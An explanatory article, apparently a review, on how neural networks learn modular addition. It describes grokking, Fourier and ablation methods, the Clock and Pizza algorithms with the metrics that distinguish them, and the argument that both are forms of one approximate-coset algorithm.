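# Different networks learning different algorithms for the same arithmetic task

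## Modular addition and how a network's method is worked out

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number p, called the modulus, as hours do on a clock face. The result is the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers a and b is divided by p. With p = 12, for example, 8 + 6 gives 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned on examples during training until the outputs are correct. Even fairly small networks can learn to get every modular sum right. Two such networks give the same answers, but they may not compute them in the same way.

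Networks trained on modular addition give identical answers, so their answers can't show whether they use the same method. Researchers who have looked inside the networks disagree. Some find two different procedures, which they call Clock and Pizza, while others find one procedure in two forms. The dispute bears on the universality hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the claim that networks trained on related tasks converge to similar internal solutions, whatever their design and initial random weights. If the hypothesis is right, what is learned from a careful study of one network applies to others. The strong form requires the particular features to match, while the weak form requires only that the solutions belong to the same family.

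Whether two networks count as similar also depends on whether one compares their algorithms or their circuits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) define the algorithm as the procedure that computes the answer and the circuit as the way neurons carry out that procedure. They trained two networks on the same data from the same starting weights and changed only how strongly the training signal acted on each neuron. Both networks learned the same periodic computation, but it occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in one and 254 in the other.

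### A small table of unordered symbols

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs. They trained networks on a random 80% of the pairs and used accuracy on the rest to tell whether a network had learned a rule or only stored answers. With so few pairs, a researcher can run a trained network on every input and record what every neuron does.

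The network receives each number as a token, a symbol with no size or neighbours, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. They also point out that if p is prime, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo p is, for such a network, the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed.

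Take p = 7. The powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 when divided by 7, so 2 corresponds to 3² and 6 to 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 modulo 7 adds the exponents 2 and 3, giving 3⁵, which corresponds to 5. The inputs contain no information about the order of the numbers, so any order inside a trained network must come from the pattern of right answers.

### From tokens to an answer

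The first part of the network is the embedding, which gives each token a list of numbers (128 numbers per token in many of these experiments). The lists start out random, and training adjusts them. The network then combines the embeddings of a and b. The simplest way is to add them. A transformer, the design behind large language models, instead uses attention, which takes a weighted sum of the vectors at different positions. The weights depend on the inputs, so attention can multiply something computed from a by something computed from b.

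The result goes to a hidden layer. Each neuron there takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. A last set of weights converts the neurons' outputs, their activations, into one score for each possible answer c. This score is the logit, and the answer with the highest logit wins. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study the plainest version, which fits on one line:

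logit(c) = Σ v(m, c) · ReLU( u(m) · (E(a) + E(b)) )

Here E(a) and E(b) are the embeddings, u(m) holds the incoming weights of neuron m, v(m, c) is the weight from that neuron to answer c, and the sum runs over all neurons. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one. Training lowers the loss, a measure of error that keeps falling as the margin grows, even after every answer is right. Most of these experiments add weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, so weights stay large only if they lower the loss enough to offset that pull.

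A network trained on part of the table often starts to generalise long after it has memorised the training pairs. Power and colleagues, who called this "grokking", trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It had nearly all the training pairs right in under 1,000 steps, showed hardly any sign of generalising before 100,000, and took close to a million to do as well on the held-out pairs. Weight decay seems to influence grokking strongly, though it is probably not required. A common explanation is that stored answers need larger weights than a general rule does, so weight decay slowly favours the rule. In line with this, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar restraint, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) ranks weight decay as the dominant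 factor. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay persists without it.

### Circles and frequencies

After training, the embeddings often lie on circles. On a circle of frequency k, a whole number, the token a sits at the point

E(a) = ( cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p) ).

The frequency is the number of times the tokens 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle before they return to the start. With k = 1 they stand in counting order. With other values they don't. For p = 7 and k = 3, each step from a to a + 1 moves three places forward out of seven:

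| Token a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the circle (3a mod 7) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The tokens around this circle run in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, each 5 more than the one before, modulo 7. McCracken and colleagues call this increment the step size. For a prime modulus, it is the number whose product with k is 1 modulo that prime (here 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7). Relabelling the tokens by step size puts the circle back in counting order, so neurons of different frequencies can look the same after their inputs are relabelled.

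Circles suit the task because angles wrap around, as sums do in modular addition. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b, ignoring full turns. On the circle above, token 4 is at place 5 and token 5 is at place 1. The places add to 6, which is where token 2 sits, and 4 + 5 is 2 modulo 7.

One circle gives a poor margin, though. Suppose a network scores each answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the right one. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.62, a margin of 0.38. With p = 59, the neighbours score 0.994, so slight noise would change the network's choice. A second frequency helps because it gives the right answer different neighbours. With p = 7 and both k = 1 and k = 3, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.40, which raises the margin from 38% of the top score to 80%.

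Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 distinct frequencies for p = 59 and 56 for p = 113. The p = 113 network that Nanda and colleagues examined in most detail relied on five of the 56.

### Inferring the method

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's weights and activations to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers can't read the procedure off directly, so they propose one and then look for evidence that would be unlikely if the proposal were wrong.

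Analysis can start with the embedding, which has 128 numbers per token, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the tokens differ most, and a plot of the first two often shows a circle. The circle is good evidence that the network has an order for its tokens, but weak evidence about the later computation, because the Clock and Pizza algorithms start from the same circles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that they differ only in what happens to the embeddings after attention.

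A network's embeddings can also contain circles that it hardly uses. Zhong and colleagues found six circles in one network's embeddings. Three of them alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. Only about 34% of their successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and some of the rest had tokens arranged along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Claims about networks with circular embeddings therefore cover only a selected group of the networks that learn the task.

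Fourier analysis rewrites any list of numbers indexed by the tokens as a sum of waves, one for each frequency, and measures how much of each wave is present. Since every list can be written this way, the sum is evidence of the network's method only if a few frequencies dominate. Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 frequencies had substantial weight in the embedding, and that later parts of the network made significant use of just five. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency captured over 85% of the neuron's variation. He and colleagues saw the same specialisation in a two-layer network with p = 23, where each neuron's weights traced one cosine wave, though the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies.

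Fourier analysis requires the researcher to choose an order for the tokens, and the wrong order can hide the frequencies a network uses. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113. With the tokens in counting order, the embedding showed no preferred frequency, and none of the 512 neurons passed the test for a single frequency. Earlier researchers had seen this flat spectrum and concluded that multiplication needs every frequency. Nguyen then sorted the tokens by their exponents as powers of 3, as in the p = 7 example above. Four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons passed.

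These two tools describe what is present but don't show what the output depends on. To find that out, researchers delete or replace parts of the network and run it again. Nanda and colleagues removed each frequency from the logits, one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. They also took the 433 neurons that formulas described well and replaced them with those formulas, which raised the loss by 3% but did not reduce accuracy.

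They repeated these deletions throughout training to trace how grokking happened. The network memorised answers for about the first 1,400 passes through the data, built up the periodic mechanism until about pass 9,400, and then lost the memorised answers. Held-out accuracy jumped only in that last stage, so the mechanism was in place well before there was any sign of it in the test results.

He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to about 4% with the identity and the cube, which is what guessing would give with 23 possible answers. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and across many neurons the x parts cancel, so the network depends on the part of the function that has the same value for x and −x.

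Tests of this kind show that the output depends on a part, or that a substitute works well enough, but they reveal less about the steps in between. Deleting a part may do no harm only because another part does the same work, since these networks often run several copies of a procedure in parallel. A successful substitute can also mislead. When Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's logits with a weighted sum of five cosines of a + b − c, one per key frequency, the loss improved. But that sum peaks at the right answer by construction, so it would give correct answers in place of the logits of almost any network that solves the task.

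The closeness of the fit is more informative than the accuracy. It is usually measured by the share of variance explained, which is the fraction of the variation in the logits that disappears when the formula's predictions are subtracted. The five cosines explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits (113 × 113 × 113), a close fit for a formula with five adjustable numbers.

Still, a high share of explained variance is weak evidence for a formula until it has been compared with a rival. For one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits of each isolated circle. The missing quarter could have been mistaken for noise, but the Pizza formula explained 99%. The two formulas differ only by a factor that depends on a − b. For a single circle, with the best scaling, either one explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the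 variance in the other, so the wrong formula would score roughly 80%.

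## Clock and Pizza as two different algorithms

The main evidence that these networks learn different algorithms comes from comparing two procedures, Clock and Pizza, which both represent a and b as points on the same circles. Clock adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying numbers computed from a by numbers computed from b. Pizza averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint, which requires only absolute values. Averaging loses information that adding the angles keeps, so Pizza should do badly on certain pairs that Clock handles well, and researchers can test for this in a trained network.

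In the formulas below, w is 2πk/p, the angle from a to a + 1 on a circle of frequency k.

### Clock adds the angles

Nanda and colleagues first found this procedure in the p = 113 transformer described earlier, a one-layer model with four attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run side by side. They called it Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it Clock. The procedure has three steps.

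1. The embedding places a at (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b at (cos(wb), sin(wb)).
2. The network combines the two into the point for a + b, using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. It compares that point with the point for each possible answer c by a dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results:

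   logit(c) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

For 10 + 3 modulo 12 on a circle with k = 1, each step is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, the point (0, 1). The identities give (0.866, 0.5), the point at 30°, which represents 1. The logit of 1 is 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 each get cos(30°) = 0.866, and the margin is 0.134. Every other pair has the same margin because the formula depends only on a + b − c.

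The second step needs products of a wave in a and a wave in b, and attention can supply them. In this network each head gave a share A of its weight to a and the rest to b, and the share itself followed a wave. Leaving out a similar sine term, it was

A ≈ ½ + g·(cos(wa) − cos(wb))

for some constant g. With the sine term included, this formula explained about 98% or 99% of the variance in each head. If the head carries the value v(a) from a and v(b) from b, its output is

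A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + g·(cos(wa) − cos(wb))·(v(a) − v(b)).

Suppose v(a) is sin(wa). Multiplying out the last part gives sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb) with a minus sign, which is the second identity, plus terms that involve only a or only b.

The best evidence for the second and third steps comes from the weights that run from the neurons to the logits. With 113 possible answers, these weights could hold up to 113 independent patterns, but they consist almost entirely of ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each pattern takes its input from one combination of the neurons. If the network runs Clock, the combination behind the cos(wc) pattern should equal cos(w(a + b)), up to scale. Nanda and colleagues found that the combinations closely matched this prediction, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained across the ten. A pure Pizza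 network would score about 81% on the same check. Keeping only these ten combinations halved the loss, while removing them pushed the loss above that of uniform guessing. Four more networks that differed only in their random initialization gave the same kind of result, each with three or four frequencies that varied from run to run.

Two of the four attention heads worked at frequencies 35 and 52 and multiplied in the way just described. The other two both worked at frequency 42, but their waves had opposite signs and cancelled, so together these heads passed on the plain sum of the two embeddings. Attention therefore multiplied for only two of the five frequencies, and the products for the other three presumably came from the ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues credit the second step to attention and the neurons jointly. They don't explain how neurons that receive only a sum could produce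 something like a product, though the Pizza algorithm is one way to do so.

### Pizza averages the points

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59. Model B had ordinary attention, and they concluded that it ran Clock. In Model A they fixed the attention at a constant, so that a and b always counted equally and the network could only add their embeddings before the ReLU neurons. They concluded that Model A ran Pizza. (One sentence in section 4 of their paper swaps the two labels, but the measurements show that it's a slip.)

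Pizza places a and b on a circle exactly as Clock does. As the published version by Zhong and colleagues sets it out, the network then averages the two points. The midpoint is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction is half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite to that when the factor in front is negative. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The network next doubles the angle and keeps the distance. Doubling also settles the question of sign, since two opposite directions, such as 15° and 195°, both double to 30°. A dot product with the point for c then gives

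logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b.

The Pizza algorithm gets its name from the way it divides a circle into slices. With p = 12 and 12 written for 0, the pairs 2 + 3, 1 + 4, 12 + 5, 11 + 6, 10 + 7 and 9 + 8 all sum to 5, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to the line for any other answer form two thin slices on opposite sides of the circle. The twelve answers make 24 slices, and the network has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

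For 10 + 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which is 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. But the logit is now 0.259 for 1 and 0.224 for its neighbours, so the margin is 0.035, about a quarter of Clock's.

Pizza fails on pairs of numbers that sit directly opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, at 30° and 210°. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so every logit is zero. No later step could recover the sum from the midpoint alone, because 2 and 8 have the same midpoint but a different sum. Clock handles 1 + 7 with its usual margin of 0.134.

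When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, a pair that differs by 29 has a factor of 0.03, which shrinks an already small margin to almost nothing. On a circle with k = 17 the same pair isn't nearly opposite, and its factor is 0.44. So several frequencies help a Pizza network in two ways. They separate the right answer from its neighbours, as they do for Clock, and they cover for one another's weak pairs. Model A relied mainly on the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, for which the formula gives these factors:

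| Difference a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Model A's embedding also contained another kind of repair. For each main circle there was a second circle of twice the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Two numbers that are opposite on the first circle land on the same spot on the second, so their midpoint there is on the rim and has a clear direction. That direction is already w(a + b), so the network has no angle to double. The circle adds

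−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logits, where w still belongs to the main circle. For opposite numbers cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the whole term favours the right answer just where the main circle is silent. When Zhong and colleagues isolated these circles, the formula explained 97% to 98% of the variance in the logits.

The extra circles seem to matter mostly early in training. In a similar network trained for 600 passes through the data, removing one such circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the finished Model A, they are the three circles the network hardly uses. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay removes them once the main circles perform well enough together.

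### How ReLU neurons double an angle

A ReLU neuron can't double an angle by itself, but a few of them can come close. Two neurons make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values then make a rough doubling, because for any angle t

|cos(t)| − |sin(t)| ≈ cos(2t).

If the midpoint is (x, y), the first coordinate of the doubled point is roughly |x| − |y|, and the second is roughly (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 10 + 3, these are 0.183 and 0.095, which put the point at about 27°. The exact direction is 30°, but 1 still has the highest score.

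Eight ReLU neurons would be enough for this version, but trained networks use more and get a smoother result. Zhong and colleagues analyzed a network without attention in which 44 neurons served a single circle. They wrote out all 44 terms and plotted their sum as the midpoint's direction t went round the circle. The curve closely followed a cosine of 2t, up to a shift. This shows that the neurons double the angle, but the list of terms doesn't explain why their sum is so close to a cosine.

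In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained constant-attention transformers with p = 59 and examined each neuron's preferred direction, the direction of midpoint that activates it most. They found that each neuron's output weights form a wave over the possible answers that peaks at double the preferred direction. In their main example, this relation held almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit).

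For example, a midpoint at 15° most strongly activates the neurons that prefer 15°, and those raise the logits of answers near the correct one, 30°. Neurons that prefer 5° and 25° respond a little less, and equally. They push towards 10° and 50° respectively, so on average they also push towards 30°. The same is true of every pair of neurons whose preferred angles are equally far from 15° on either side.

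If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread directions, their sum would be an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU( cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) ) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ sets a neuron's preferred direction and runs from −π to π. The right-hand side has the form of the Clock logit. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| multiplies every neuron's input equally, so it comes outside the integral and turns the result into the Pizza logit. A real network has a finite number of neurons per frequency, so its sum approximates the integral as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This is why Yip and colleagues describe the layer as doing numerical integration.

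In the main network, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also derived limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. These limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%, though any limit below 100% still rules something out. In 100 of 151 networks with different random starts, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and all the measured errors were below 10% for 295 of them.

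The integral is stronger evidence for Pizza than a close fit to the logits would be, because the doubling is visible in the weights themselves. Puzzlingly, though, Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted the full logits of their main network better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and when they kept only the |x| half, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.99 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.

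The cause was a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It passes through the x half of the ReLU and adds a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, the same expression Zhong and colleagues found for accompanying pizzas. If this term has 0.42 times the weight of the main one, the overall factor stays between about 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, whereas the Pizza factor alone runs from 0 to 1. Because the factor no longer falls near 0 for any pair, the network produces logits close to Clock's even though it never multiplies a by b. Weight decay may explain why the extra term survived here but faded in Model A, since Yip and colleagues set it at 0.01 and Zhong and colleagues at 2. Whether such a network counts as Pizza depends on whether one classifies it by its operations or its outputs.

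### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two metrics to sort trained networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, measures how closely the gradient of logit(c) with respect to the embedding of a lines up with its gradient with respect to the embedding of b. Each gradient measures how much the logit changes when each number in the embedding changes slightly. The alignment is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the average alignment over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

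A Pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change in either has the same effect and the score should be 1. In a Clock network, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. On a single circle, the logit's gradient with respect to a's embedding is the point for c − b, and its gradient with respect to b's embedding is the point for c − a. The angle between them is w(a − b), so their alignment averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

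Model A's high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because constant attention forces the model to add the embeddings before it does anything else, which would make its gradients nearly symmetric whatever it learned. The score does rule out a Clock that multiplies a by b in the attention step, which is how Zhong and colleagues recommend using it. Model B has ordinary attention, which allows either result, so its 33% reflects what it learned. That is well above the zero of an ideal Clock, so Model B isn't a perfect example of one.

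The other number is distance irrelevance, which measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. To compute it, one groups the pairs by a − b, finds the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, and averages these over the groups. Dividing by the standard deviation over all pairs gives the score:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

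A distance irrelevance of 0 means the difference alone determines the correct logit, as in the Pizza formula. A score near 1 means knowing the difference hardly helps. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat scores up to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher scores as typical of Clock. When the two metrics conflict, they classify a network with low distance irrelevance as Pizza.

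A low score is more informative than a high one, because the Pizza formula predicts exactly which pairs should have weak logits. In an ideal Clock every correct logit is the same, so both spreads are zero and the ratio is undefined. A high score in a real Clock network therefore reflects some departure from the algorithm that happens not to follow a − b. In Model B the correct logits varied with a + b, which Zhong and colleagues hadn't expected. They guess that the network computes the point for the sum almost exactly but compares it with the possible answers imperfectly.

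In the most convincing test, Zhong and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a version that kept only one circle, left every other weight unchanged, and ran all the sums again. Model A got 32.8% of them right, compared with the 1.7% expected from guessing. Its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts for pairs that are nearly opposite on the remaining circle. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. Model A's isolated circles also fitted the Pizza formula much better than the Clock formula, with about 99% of the variance explained against 75%.

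Keeping the six largest principal components, enough for three circles, raised Model A's accuracy to 91.4% and Model B's to 100%. Model A's three main circles alone give 99.7%, so the six largest components probably don't match them exactly. Either way, Model A gets most sums wrong with one circle and nearly all right with three, as the table of factors would suggest.

The two models therefore respond differently to the same intervention, as the formulas predict. This is good evidence that Model A follows the Pizza formula. The evidence that Model B does something else in its attention step is weaker, and later work, including *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputes it after re-examining networks that Zhong and colleagues released.

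### From Pizza to Clock by degrees

Model A and Model B are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues defined an attention rate between 0 and 1 that mixes them:

attention used = rate × learned attention + (1 − rate) × constant attention

"The Clock and the Pizza" analyzes many one-layer transformers trained at random attention rates, keeping only those with circular embeddings and perfect held-out accuracy. Models with low rates mostly learned Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned Clock, with a fairly clear boundary between them. The pattern held when the models used a smoother function in place of ReLU, had separate embeddings for the two inputs, or received an equals sign as part of the input.

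The boundary also depends on the network's width, which is the length of its embeddings. Across widths from 32 to 512, with four ReLU neurons for each unit of width, wider networks switched to Clock at a higher attention rate. "The Clock and the Pizza" attributes this to extra width increasing the capacity of the ordinary layers, while attention still provides only one weight per token in each head. Full attention leaves a network free to multiply a by b, but the network doesn't always do so. Several attempts to train networks of width 1,024 with full attention produced one Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995.

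Removing attention does not always produce Pizza. Zhong and colleagues also trained simple networks without attention. Those that added the two embeddings became more Pizza-like with an extra layer. A one-layer network that placed the embeddings side by side behaved very differently, with very high distance irrelevance and fewer circular embeddings. Sager and colleagues also placed the two inputs side by side in networks without attention. They tested a range of training methods, and none of those that led to grokking produced Pizza. How a network first combines the inputs seems to matter as much as whether it has attention.

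Some networks near the boundary between Clock and Pizza have intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, with some circles that work as Clock and others that work as Pizza. Their metrics average over the whole network, so an intermediate score could come from such a mixture or from a single procedure that is partly both. A network's scores can also change as it trains. In one run with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

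Hybrids make it hard to give each network one label, but they aren't evidence against there being two procedures. The dependence on width and attention rate supports there being two. Networks tend to learn the procedure whose operations their design makes easy, which is hard to explain if Clock and Pizza are only two descriptions of the same computation. A single procedure whose dependence on a − b varies in strength with the design would explain this more easily, and these experiments don't rule that out.

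### Networks without clean circles

Most of the networks that learned the task had no clean circles, as noted earlier, so all of these comparisons leave them out. To select the circular ones, Zhong and colleagues took the four largest principal components of each embedding and measured how closely each one followed a single cosine wave. A network counted as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. The share that passed was far lower among deeper networks:

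| Layers | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Non-circular embeddings also turned up more at low attention rates.

The two thirds of one-layer networks that fail the filter don't necessarily use a third algorithm. The filter is strict, and it uses principal components, which can blend two circles of similar size, so a network with two good circles could still fail. Yip and colleagues judged their networks by the frequencies of the neurons instead, and 100 of 151 passed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yip and colleagues trained only constant-attention networks and used much less weight decay, but they suggest that the measured share of networks with clean frequencies depends a good deal on the test.

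The non-circular networks are a gap in the evidence. The formulas for Clock and Pizza both start from points on a circle, so neither explains how some of these networks, whose tokens lie along a line, find the answer. Some networks that the filter excluded still had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity of Pizza, which hints that they may run a related algorithm. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis to later work.

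## The case that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues, based mainly at McGill University, argue that Clock and Pizza follow the same plan even though they do different arithmetic. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a web of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Two programs can store the list of points differently and compile to very different machine code, yet both run breadth-first search.

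In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also make the more specific and more easily tested claim that Clock and Pizza are two stages of a single computation. The first layer of neurons receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, as in Pizza, and the products that define Clock appear only later, in deeper layers and in the logits. If that is right, Model B does little or no multiplying in its attention step, and Zhong and colleagues were wrong to call it a Clock.

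### Splitting one sum into smaller ones

The proposed plan is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which applies when a modulus is a product of smaller numbers with no common factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. By the theorem, each number from 0 to 90 has a different pair of remainders modulo 7 and 13. Thirteen of these numbers leave a remainder of 3 modulo 7 (3, 10, 17, 24 and so on), and seven leave a remainder of 10 modulo 13 (10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88). Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder modulo a divisor of the modulus.

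This makes it possible to replace one sum modulo 91 with two easier ones. For 60 + 41, the two numbers modulo 7 are 4 and 6, which add to 3. Modulo 13 they are 8 and 2, which add to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with those remainders is 10, which matches 101 − 91.

Waves can represent remainders. With p = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same value at all numbers with the same remainder modulo 7. A wave of frequency 7 does the same for remainders modulo 13.

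McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. But their networks often learned just one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that didn't, and they found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. Networks also learn prime moduli such as 59 and 113 just as well, though these can't be split into smaller factors. The group concluded that the networks use the theorem's method with sets that only roughly resemble cosets.

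### Approximate cosets

The looser plan is built from simple neurons. A simple neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of one frequency k:

input = cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

Here w is 2πk/p, as before. The input is largest when a = s and b = t. The neuron's output weights form a third wave, cos(w(c − s − t)), so the neuron mostly raises the logits of answers near s + t on its circle.

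To compare neurons of different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues relabelled each neuron's inputs by step size. They did this for one neuron from a network without attention, one from Model A and one from Model B, and the three resulting curves looked essentially the same.

Comparing p = 66 with p = 67 shows what "approximate" means. With p = 66 and k = 11, a cosine wave repeats every six numbers, so 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 all get the value 1. They belong to an exact coset. With p = 67 and the same frequency, the wave doesn't repeat within the range, and those six numbers get 1, 0.996, 0.982, 0.961, 0.930 and 0.892. The neuron no longer treats them as equivalent, but they are still close neighbours on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours an approximate coset. For a step size d, it is the set

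{c − id, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + jd}

for some numbers of steps i and j.

The paper that makes this case proves that a simple neuron in the first layer switches on only for approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers respond to combinations of them. The proof is short because, as the paper acknowledges, any neuron with a wave-shaped input would satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore adds little evidence of its own, and the case depends on how simple real neurons are.

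Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify it. Model A's main frequencies, 17, 3 and 44, have step sizes of 7, 20 and 4, ignoring direction. If the right answer is 10, the nearest wrong answers are 3 and 17 on the circle for k = 17, 30 and 49 on the circle for k = 3, and 6 and 14 on the circle for k = 44. Suppose each circle scores an answer by the cosine of its angular distance from 10, and the three scores are added with equal weight. The right answer then scores 3. The best wrong answers, 30 and 49, each score 0.994 from k = 3, 0.862 from k = 44 and 0.080 from k = 17, for a total of 1.936. The margin is 35% of the top score, compared with 0.6% for a single circle.

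### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a decent margin. They assume that it picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, so that the right answer scores m. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, a success probability ρ of 0.95 and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, the numerator is 8.155 + 4.605 = 12.760 and the denominator is 3.447 − 1 = 2.447. The ratio is 5.21, so six frequencies are enough, and they should give a margin above 0.6 out of 6. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the formula gives nine for p = 4,999. The exact theorem scales similarly, because a number p has at most log₂ p prime factors. The proof relies on several approximations,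 and McCracken and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, so six is an estimate.

To check how fast the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, the group trained networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers on moduli up to 4,013. In every design, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

Trained networks often use fewer than six. Model A relied mainly on three, and the 100 cleanly periodic networks that Yip and colleagues studied averaged 3.6. This may be partly because networks don't learn frequencies independently at random. Among 100,000 small networks trained with p = 91, those that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. Circles with such closely related frequencies tend to favour some of the same wrong answers, so combining them helps less.

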